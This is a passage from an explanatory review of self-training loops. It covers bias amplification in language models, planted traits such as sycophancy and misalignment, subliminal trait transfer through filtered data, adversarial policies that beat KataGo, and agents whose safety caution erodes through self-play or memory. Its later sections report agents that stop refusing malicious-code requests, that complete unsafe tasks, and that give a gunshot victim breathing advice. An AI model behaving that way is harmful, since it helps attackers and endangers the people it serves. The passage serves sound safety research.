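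A majority-vote reward is closer to beam search than to sampling, so it would also enlarge the majority of nurses.

### Gender and occupation in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for unequal treatment in a language model that trains on its own writing. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 28,000 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, repeating this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one. In the "few-shot" version, the model was given three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

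The researchers also varied what carried over between rounds. In some runs, every round restarted from the same early model, so only the text passed from one round to the next. In others, each round continued training from the previous round's weights, so changes could build up in the weights as well.

After each round, the model read real biographies from outside its training set and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, Proskurina and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on men and on women. They combined the differences into a root mean square, which gives larger differences extra weight. The table shows this score in percentage points. It was 13.2 after the initial training on real biographies.

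| Further rounds | Real text only | Seeded, restarted | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, restarted | Few-shot, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 17.9 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

The model that kept training on real text is the right baseline, and its gap stayed the same or shrank slightly. All four self-training loops had a larger gap than this baseline in every round. This is fairly good evidence that the generated text widened the gap, since more training alone did not.

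Whether the gap grows over the rounds is much less clear. Much of the increase came in the first round. After that, the seeded runs that restarted show no trend, and the few-shot run that continued peaked in round 2 and then fell almost to its starting level. By then that run identified only 72% of professions correctly, down from 80%, so it had not really recovered. The study gives one figure per round with no margin of error, and a swing from 17.4 to 14.2 and back up to 18.3 suggests that the margin is wide.

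Much of the score also comes from a few professions. In the seeded run that continued, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise when the gaps are squared, as they are in the score. The model mistook female attorneys for paralegals more often than male ones, and the gap grew from 21 to 49 percentage points. It mistook male nurses for physicians more often than female ones, and that gap grew from 9 to 43 points. Both errors match gender stereotypes. But only about 9% of the nurses in the test were men, and the gap shrank for some professions, such as rapper.

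Other tests of stereotyping gave conflicting results. The SoFA score, which measures how much the model's probabilities for stereotyped statements vary with gender, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the same run. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired, nearly identical sentences, the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 58% of pairs at first, 61% after one round and 56% after five.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before general ability does, so ordinary tests would miss the problem. The first round of the seeded run supports this, because the gap rose by nearly 3 points while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved. Its later fall in MMLU, from 42% to 32%, is weak evidence about the effect of self-training, because the model trained only on real biographies also fell, to 35%, after one fewer round.

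### Political slant

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of US political news, and its writing leaned further to the right as the rounds went on. They also tried three remedies for model collapse: training long enough for the model to nearly memorise each data set, including some human-written articles in every round, and keeping all the data from earlier rounds.

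In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that the last two remedies worked against both collapse and political slant. In the published version, from December 2025, they concluded that the slant grew even when a remedy had kept collapse under control. They also found that the two problems were associated with largely different sets of neurons, and that bias increased in their simulations without any sampling error. If the published version is right, a developer who has prevented collapse can't assume that the slant has stopped too. But the conclusion reversed between versions, so it deserves some caution.

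Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They used tweets by US senators, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% drawn from the left-leaning half of the collection. Over 20 generations, they trained each new model on a growing pool of human and generated tweets, and used a larger language model to rate the tweets' political leaning.

When the human tweets were strongly partisan in either direction, the generated tweets became more moderate. When the human tweets leaned moderately left, the generated ones leaned further left, and when the human tweets leaned moderately right, the generated ones came to lean left. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer, as expected if repeated copying loses unusual material. Self-training therefore does not always increase political bias. GPT-2 drifted right on news, while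 these models, which have between 1 and 2 billion weights, mostly drifted towards the middle on tweets.

In real use, a model's behaviour also affects who uses it. If it serves one group of users badly, they send it fewer questions, so the next training set has less material from them. Yaxuan Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this process, which they call a "self-consuming performative loop". In their experiments on three tasks, one kind of bias, the model's preference for some kinds of output, increased over the rounds, while another, the difference in quality between groups, decreased.

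### Traits that researchers planted

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned models to show one of seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice, hopelessness, a superstitious belief in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and contempt for humanity. Each model then produced the training data for the next.

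GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait's score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above its starting level.

In the first experiments, the models answered questions in a chat format, and each cycle restarted from the original model. Most traits held steady or faded, and small changes in the setup could stop the others from growing. The luck trait grew with 24 planted examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 planted examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Traits were more stable with more data, and with enough of it, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

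Other models wrote free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pretraining on a web full of generated text. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment.

Roe and colleagues then repeated the chat runs that had amplified the trait, using new random seeds. When they kept the original model with the planted trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it again. When they planted the trait from scratch, only one of 170 did. The second figure understates how often amplification happens, because the planting often failed and left many repeats with little to amplify. For hopelessness, two extra examples could determine whether a model showed the trait often or barely at all.

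Where traits did grow in the chat and document experiments, the writing usually deteriorated badly. The luckiest model eventually produced little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since a developer would notice and nobody would want to use such a model. But the safeguard is incomplete, because sycophantic models became repetitive but stayed fluent, and they praised people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

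### Restarting and continuing

Preference training gave a different result. In this method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses to the same question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training increases the quantity

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y^+)$ and $\pi(y^-)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same probabilities for a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages moving away from the reference.

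In each round, Roe and colleagues took the preferred responses from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates a company whose users always prefer the newest version. When each round started from the previous round's weights, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. The bliss and luck traits grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. The answers mostly stayed coherent, but their sentences became much shorter.

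The growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large data set and a constant learning rate, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

The formula helps explain the difference because its reference was whichever model the round started from. With restarts, this was always the original model, so the method kept pulling the model back towards it. With continued training, the reference changed along with the model, and each round discouraged only large departures from the round before. Many small changes in the same direction could then add up to a large departure from the original.

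However, Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they ran the document experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct without restarts, so continuing from the last weights was not enough by itself. Training on documents teaches a model to imitate its predecessor, whereas preference training also pushes it away from an older model that shows less of the trait. In another variant, the rejected responses came from the model of two rounds earlier, and the traits still grew. A small difference between successive versions was apparently enough for preference training to strengthen the traits each round.

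Some theory predicts stronger amplification than this. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) borrows a model from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner combines what it hears with its existing inclinations, so over many generations the inclinations come to dominate. According to Roe and colleagues, the paper proves that repeated training must amplify a model's existing biases, and confirms this with an experiment on response length that also used DPO. Planted traits grew under DPO too, so the experiments agree more than the papers' titles suggest.

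### How much planted personas reveal about prejudice

Roe and colleagues' results are reassuring about personas, but there are reasons to hesitate before applying them to social bias.

Planted traits differ from prejudice about gender or race mainly in where the bias is located. In the planted-trait experiments, the original model had little or none of the trait, so restarting from that model removed it, and the trait could survive only in the generated text. Prejudice about gender or race usually comes from pretraining, so a restart brings it back at full strength, and the generated text may then add to it. This could be why the biographies widened the gender gap even when Proskurina and colleagues restarted every round, while most planted traits only held steady or faded. Restarting, which Roe and colleagues recommend as a defence, would therefore limit the growth of a prejudice without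 removing what was there at the start.

The traits were also easy to see. A judge model can recognise contempt for humanity in a single answer, but much social bias shows up only across many decisions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes research in which models spoke well of African Americans when asked directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of Standard American English who had said the same things. Training to match human preferences reduced the open bias but apparently not the hidden one. A scoring method like the one for personas would have missed the hidden bias.

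The persona experiments, however, were much stronger than the biography experiment. They covered seven traits, models with up to 70 billion weights, and hundreds of runs with repeats, while the biography experiment tested one small model on one kind of text. If copying generally exaggerated whatever a model already does, the effect should have appeared in more than 12 of 270 trials. It seems more likely that copying roughly preserves a trait and that growth needs an additional cause. For prejudice, that cause might be always choosing the most likely answer, or a reward that happens to favour the stereotype.

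Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases have increased with each new generation of language models. They are comparing models that companies released one after another, rather than rounds of self-training. These models differ in size, data and training method, any of which could have caused the increase.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through generated text even after every visible reference to the trait is filtered out. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers in the right format, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.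 Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

The transfer mostly failed when the "teacher" that wrote the numbers and the "student" that learned from them were different models. It worked when both started from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let a small amount of fine-tuning move the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. One training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

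$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

So learning to imitate the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, either moves the student towards the teacher's other traits or leaves it where it was. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

Self-training usually meets this condition, because each model is a copy or a close descendant of the one before. So a company might delete every generated biography with a visible stereotype and still pass the stereotype on to the next model.

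But the calculation gives only the direction in which the student moves, not whether it overshoots the teacher. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have the trait exactly as strongly as the teacher. In Roe and colleagues' chat and document experiments, which used the same starting weights throughout, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Subliminal learning therefore better explains how a bias could survive filtering than how one could grow.

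### Biases that form between agents or during a task

All of these loops change a model's weights. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that a bias can form without weight changes, through what agents remember about one another. They set up groups of agents, typically 24, all running on the same language model. In each round, a program paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list of letters. Pairs gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last few interactions.

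Whole groups soon agreed on one name, although the agents had no information that they belonged to a group. Even when single agents with empty memories showed no preference between two names, groups settled on one much more often than the other. An agent might at first choose evenly but react slightly differently to a failure with one name than with the other, and repeated interactions can turn that difference into a lasting preference. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have predicted the outcome.

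The convention was harmless, since nobody is worse off if a group prefers one letter to another. Addison Wu and colleagues (2025) found something closer to discrimination when they had language models choose job candidates from invented social groups. The groups were equally capable, and because they were invented, the models could not have learned a prejudice about them in pretraining. The models still developed one as they saw how their choices turned out, and gave different kinds of work to different groups, probably because they explored too little. If the first candidate from a group does well in a job, the model keeps choosing that group for it and never finds out that other groups would have done just as well.

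## Weaknesses that self-play leaves in Go programs and other game players

Researchers have repeatedly beaten Go programs that are far stronger than any person, using play so weak that a beginner can defeat it. A system can keep such a weakness if it explores too little to discover it. Self-play should suffer from this less than most kinds of learning, because the opponent improves along with the program and gets better at punishing its mistakes. In theory, an idealised form of self-play even ends at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

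### Why self-play should leave nothing to exploit

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. A player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. A player who picks rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each will lose on average to someone who always plays paper, because paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses only 30%.

Game theorists call this kind of weakness *exploitability*. Let a win count as 1 and a loss as −1, and let $u(y,x)$ be the average score of strategy $y$ against strategy $x$. In a game that treats both players alike, the exploitability of $x$ is the score of its worst possible opponent:

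$$E(x)=\max_y u(y,x)$$

The even player has an exploitability of 0, and the player who favours rock has an exploitability of 0.1. When both players use strategies with an exploitability of 0, neither can gain by changing strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Every strategy breaks even against a copy of itself, including the one that favours rock, so a program's results against itself don't show how exploitable it is.

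If each new version of a program learns only to beat the last one, the program may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, avoids this by making each new version the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, that average converges to an equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that results like this raised hopes that self-play would make programs robust.

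The proof assumes that each version finds the best reply, which no program can do in Go, a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A real program learns from the positions that arise in its own games. If it misjudges a kind of position that neither copy tends to steer towards, the position rarely arises and the mistake remains. Even when the position does arise, the opposing copy misjudges it too and may not exploit the mistake.

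There was still some reason for optimism about very strong programs. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players of a real game get better. If so, only a very good Go player could beat a superhuman Go program.

### How researchers beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone could download. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

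The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers had to be able to run the network on any position, but they did not need access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so it first faced early, weaker versions, then later ones, and finally versions with more search.

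The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, at about the level of a top-100 European player. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary held one corner and left scattered stones in the large area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, they stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the area around them.

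This weakness looks like a technicality, and it was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new adversary against the corrected program, it found a much more serious weakness.

The new adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo did better with more search, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a common AI processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%.

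The adversary was not good at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's *Human games* page. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves with KataGo's network. The novice beat the adversary, the adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo would have beaten the novice easily, so Go has cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors even at a superhuman level.

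The same adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should not have won any games against them.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a popular Go server. In another game, Pelrine gave the program nine extra stones at the start and still won, although a top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

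### A ring that the network miscounts

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to it are its liberties. The opponent captures a group, removing it from the board, by filling its last liberty. A group is safe if it encloses two separate holes, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually captures the other.

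The adversary starts by building a small group that seems doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. In a game that Pelrine analysed for *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90% by move 9, before the adversary began the inside group at move 20. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture.

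In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum user, luigi, quoted an explanation from KataGo's developer, David Wu. The network seems to evaluate a group by something like tracing its stones in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until the stones run out. On a ring, the stones never run out, so the network counts the same liberties several times and might count three liberties as nine. This shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that works on rings.

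In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another forum user, RobertJasiek, asked how anyone could know this about a neural network, and Wu replied that it was not proven. The main evidence comes from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu made small edits to many positions, and the large errors appeared when a new connection closed a ring, but not when a group surrounded another one without such a connection. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The network processed them similarly up to its 25th layer, then differently in a few places in the 26th.

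By 2020 or 2021, Wu had noticed that KataGo and other programs could misjudge rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either weakness to win. Many people had watched the program's games without discovering how serious the problem was.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two defences of their own against new adversaries.

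The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against a frozen adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones.

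The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to cross the board layer by layer. Wu had suspected that this encouraged the faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which every point can use information from every other point directly. It learned entirely from self-play and won two of three games against professionals.

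None of the three defences withstood a newly trained adversary. The table gives some of the results. Compute is the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defender's, counting any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defender | Adversary's method | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
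| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly discovered variant | 512 | 81% | 5% |
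| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Most of the successful adversaries used another version of the ring, varying its size, its position or the shape of the group inside, which makes little difference to a person. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo offers two stones for no good reason. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but the adversary has set up the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's lost groups then comes back to life.

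In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, Wu described the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, distinct from the ring. Wu's best guess was that the network had learned a habit that is almost always right and missed the rare exception. The shape in the gift attack is fairly common in real games, where the rule about repetition hardly ever matters and the gift does no harm. When Wu switched to a different version of the rule, the network's predictions for these positions didn't change.

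The defences did make attacks harder. The new ring variant won 81% of its games when the nine-round KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's play, since the undefended version from 2022 beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

The 467% figure for the transformer makes the attack look more demanding than it was, because it includes 2,223 processor-days of training that the adversary's starting version had already received. The extra training against the transformer took about 410 processor-days, which is substantial but less than the defender's own 563 (73%). The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits, and that is stronger evidence that the weakness survived the change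 of design.

No published attack appears to target a KataGo network from after May 2024. According to KataGo's training site, the project began moving its main self-play run to transformer networks in August 2026. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues suggests that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself, but KataGo's new networks have learned from far more games than the small transformer in that experiment. Their robustness is unknown until somebody trains an adversary against them.

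### Whether self-play is the cause

Tseng and colleagues reasoned that a weakness shared by so many programs probably has a common cause. With convolutional networks ruled out, they named self-play as a likely one. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of evaluating positions may explore little, and could settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. They also acknowledged that the cause might be deep learning in general.

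Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* support part of this. Ordinary fights between groups come up in self-play often enough for a network to learn them, but rings are rare, and what the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings. But Wu said that rings are also rare in games between professionals, so a program that learned from human games might have the same weakness.

There is some evidence that Go networks trained without self-play are also vulnerable to this attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was convolutional and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70% of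 games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

So the weakness can arise without self-play. But the 70% is not comparable with the 97% against KataGo, because this adversary started with the ring already in place and had never trained against these networks. The 24% is probably too optimistic, because an adversary trained against these networks might do better, as newly trained adversaries did against each of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested. Ju and colleagues also didn't test the same networks after self-play. They expected self-play to make the mixed network less vulnerable, which is the opposite of what would follow from Tseng and colleagues' suspicion.

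A proper test would train two copies of one network, one on human games and the other on self-play, and then train a new adversary against each with the same amount of computing. The copy trained on human games would probably be weaker at Go, so an adversary might beat it simply by playing well. To distinguish this from a true blind spot, the experimenters could check whether the winning adversary loses to amateurs.

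A second test would train a Go program without human supervision but against more varied opponents. Both groups of researchers suggest methods that train against a population of different strategies or aim more directly at an equilibrium. One of these methods learned Stratego, which has a far larger tree of possible games than Go. If such a method produced a Go program without the ring weakness, the problem would be the narrow range of opponents in ordinary self-play, since the program would have had no more human supervision than KataGo.

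Human supervision has not prevented similar failures in image classifiers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) discusses KataGo alongside these classifiers, which usually learn from photographs that people have labelled. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. Wang and colleagues were inspired by these attacks, and noted that even the best classifiers are vulnerable to them. The Go experiments show that self-play can leave serious weaknesses in a very capable program, but they do not show that it leaves more of them than learning from people does.

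### Taking away a player's options

The adversaries in Go had to obey the rules, but the attacker in *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) could remove some of the victim's legal moves. A comparable attack outside games might disable one of a robot's motors or a service that a software agent relies on.

Most of the experiments used small versions of poker. The victim first learned by self-play with all its options. The attacker then learned which option to remove in each situation, while the victim continued to train under the restrictions without any information that an attacker was causing them. For comparison, Kujur also removed options at random.

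In a game where the victim could face about 50 situations, it lost an average of 0.10 chips per hand without interference, 1.17 with random removal and 2.57 with learned removal. In the largest game, with 5,531 situations, it lost 0.09, 0.63 and 3.00. Learned removal therefore caused 2.2 times the loss of random removal in the small game and 4.8 times in the large one. The difference remained when Kujur made both kinds of removal affect the same number of situations. In two games played on a grid, learned removal did only 1.9 and 1.4 times as much damage as random removal.

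Learned removal does more harm because a few decisions matter much more than the rest. If situation $h$ comes up with probability $\rho(h)$, the best move there is worth $Q(h,a^*)$, and the move the victim is forced to make is worth $Q(h,a_f)$, then restricting a set $S$ of situations costs roughly

$$\Delta V \approx \sum_{h\in S}\rho(h)\left[Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,a_f)\right]$$

For example, forcing a move that is 2 chips worse in a situation that comes up in 20% of hands loses an average of 0.4 chips per hand. Forcing a move that is just as good loses nothing, and random removal often does this. The formula is approximate because changing one decision also affects which situations come up later and what the moves in them are worth.

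The study is less informative about self-play than its title suggests, because losing the best move would hurt any player, however it had learned, and Kujur did not test a player taught by people. One result does hint that self-play contributes to the weakness. In one version of the poker game, a normally trained victim lost 0.58 chips per hand when the restrictions applied only during testing, and 2.65 after it had continued training under them. In self-play the opponent keeps learning too, so it could have adapted to the victim's missing options.

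Kujur tested this in the smallest poker game by freezing the opponent. The victim lost 0.84 chips per hand against the frozen opponent and 0.98 against one that kept learning. Kujur describes the larger loss as self-play amplifying the attack, but the margin of error on the first figure was 0.36, more than twice the difference between the two.

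## Loss of caution in agents that learn from their own experience

A language model that has learned to decline harmful requests could lose some of that caution just by getting better at its job, without any attacker. Shao and colleagues call this "misevolution". They looked for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow and reported unsafe behaviour in all four. They had a good comparison with the agent before it learned for some of these parts but none for the others.

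### Training on self-made coding tasks

The main test of weights used Absolute Zero, the self-play method in which one model sets and solves its own coding tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built each task from a short Python program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. Depending on the task, the model predicts the output from the program and the input, looks for an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program to fit examples of inputs and outputs.

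In the first two kinds of task, a round begins with the model reading a few earlier tasks and proposing a different one. Python runs the proposed program, and the result becomes the answer key. Software discards programs that crash, that import packages from a banned list, or that give different results when run twice. The model then attempts the task several times and Python checks the answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward for proposing the task depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts that succeeded:

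$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A proposed task receives a reward of 0.75 if two of eight attempts to solve it succeed. Trivial and impossible tasks receive nothing, which pushes the model towards tasks it can only just solve. A wrong answer receives −0.5, and a badly formatted one receives −1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the same weights for both proposing and solving.

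People supplied the starting model, the instructions, the reward rules and one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's combined score on coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6. A Llama model trained the same way occasionally produced reasoning that worried Zhao, Wu and colleagues, who called this an "uh-oh moment", but they did not measure safety.

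Shao and colleagues did, using the published models. The first three columns below give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered safely, according to an AI judge. The last column gives its refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
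| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Chance could explain a drop of 4.5 points on HarmBench, which has only 400 requests, but not the drops on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and saw a gradual decline.

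Refusals of requests for malicious code nearly disappeared after self-play. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 requests to refusing one. Nothing in Absolute Zero rewards refusing. Every valid task has an answer, and a reply that refused to give one would receive a penalty of at least 0.5. But these were base models with little safety training, and they had failed to refuse about two thirds of the malicious requests even before self-play. Their results may not predict what would happen to a carefully trained assistant.

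Two other systems started from models with more preparation. AgentGen, a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated, also became less safe. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trained on tasks that another model had matched to its current abilities. It completed something unsafe in 39.5% of 140 safety tests before training and in 55.3% afterwards. For example, it first refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media, but after training it did so. Its results for separate kinds of risk vary widely and are based on about 14 cases each. Unsafe behaviour on phishing websites rose from 18% to 71%, while on tests with "I'm not a robot" checks it fell from 44% to 12.5%.

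Shao and colleagues inspected the coding tasks from Absolute Zero and found nothing harmful in them. They then fine-tuned the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions produced during self-play, without any reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than after self-play, when it fell to 63.5%. Imitating harmless solutions was therefore enough to make the model less cautious, even without self-play training.

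The difference might come from how much of the model each method changes. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that Absolute Zero left about 46% of the 7B coding model's weights unchanged. It changed more weights than reinforcement learning on human-made tasks did, but fewer than fine-tuning. The paper did not test safety, so this explanation is only a guess.

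### Memories of past success

The largest loss of caution came from memory, with no change to the model's weights. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues put these notes in its prompt and gave it the same 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, presumably because its code was incomplete or didn't work.

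This model was very cautious to begin with, so the result is harder to dismiss than the one for Absolute Zero. But the two prompts differed in more than the notes. The first was a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The second was much longer and told it to use the strategies and memories to complete the current task. Some of the 45-point drop could come from that instruction or from the extra length, and Shao and colleagues did not test either.

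They did test a different danger, that an agent copies whatever has earned good ratings even when it is plainly wrong for the case at hand. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures that made a bad shortcut look good. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing, because that had pleased earlier patients. Claude Sonnet 4 told a patient who had been shot to call an ambulance.

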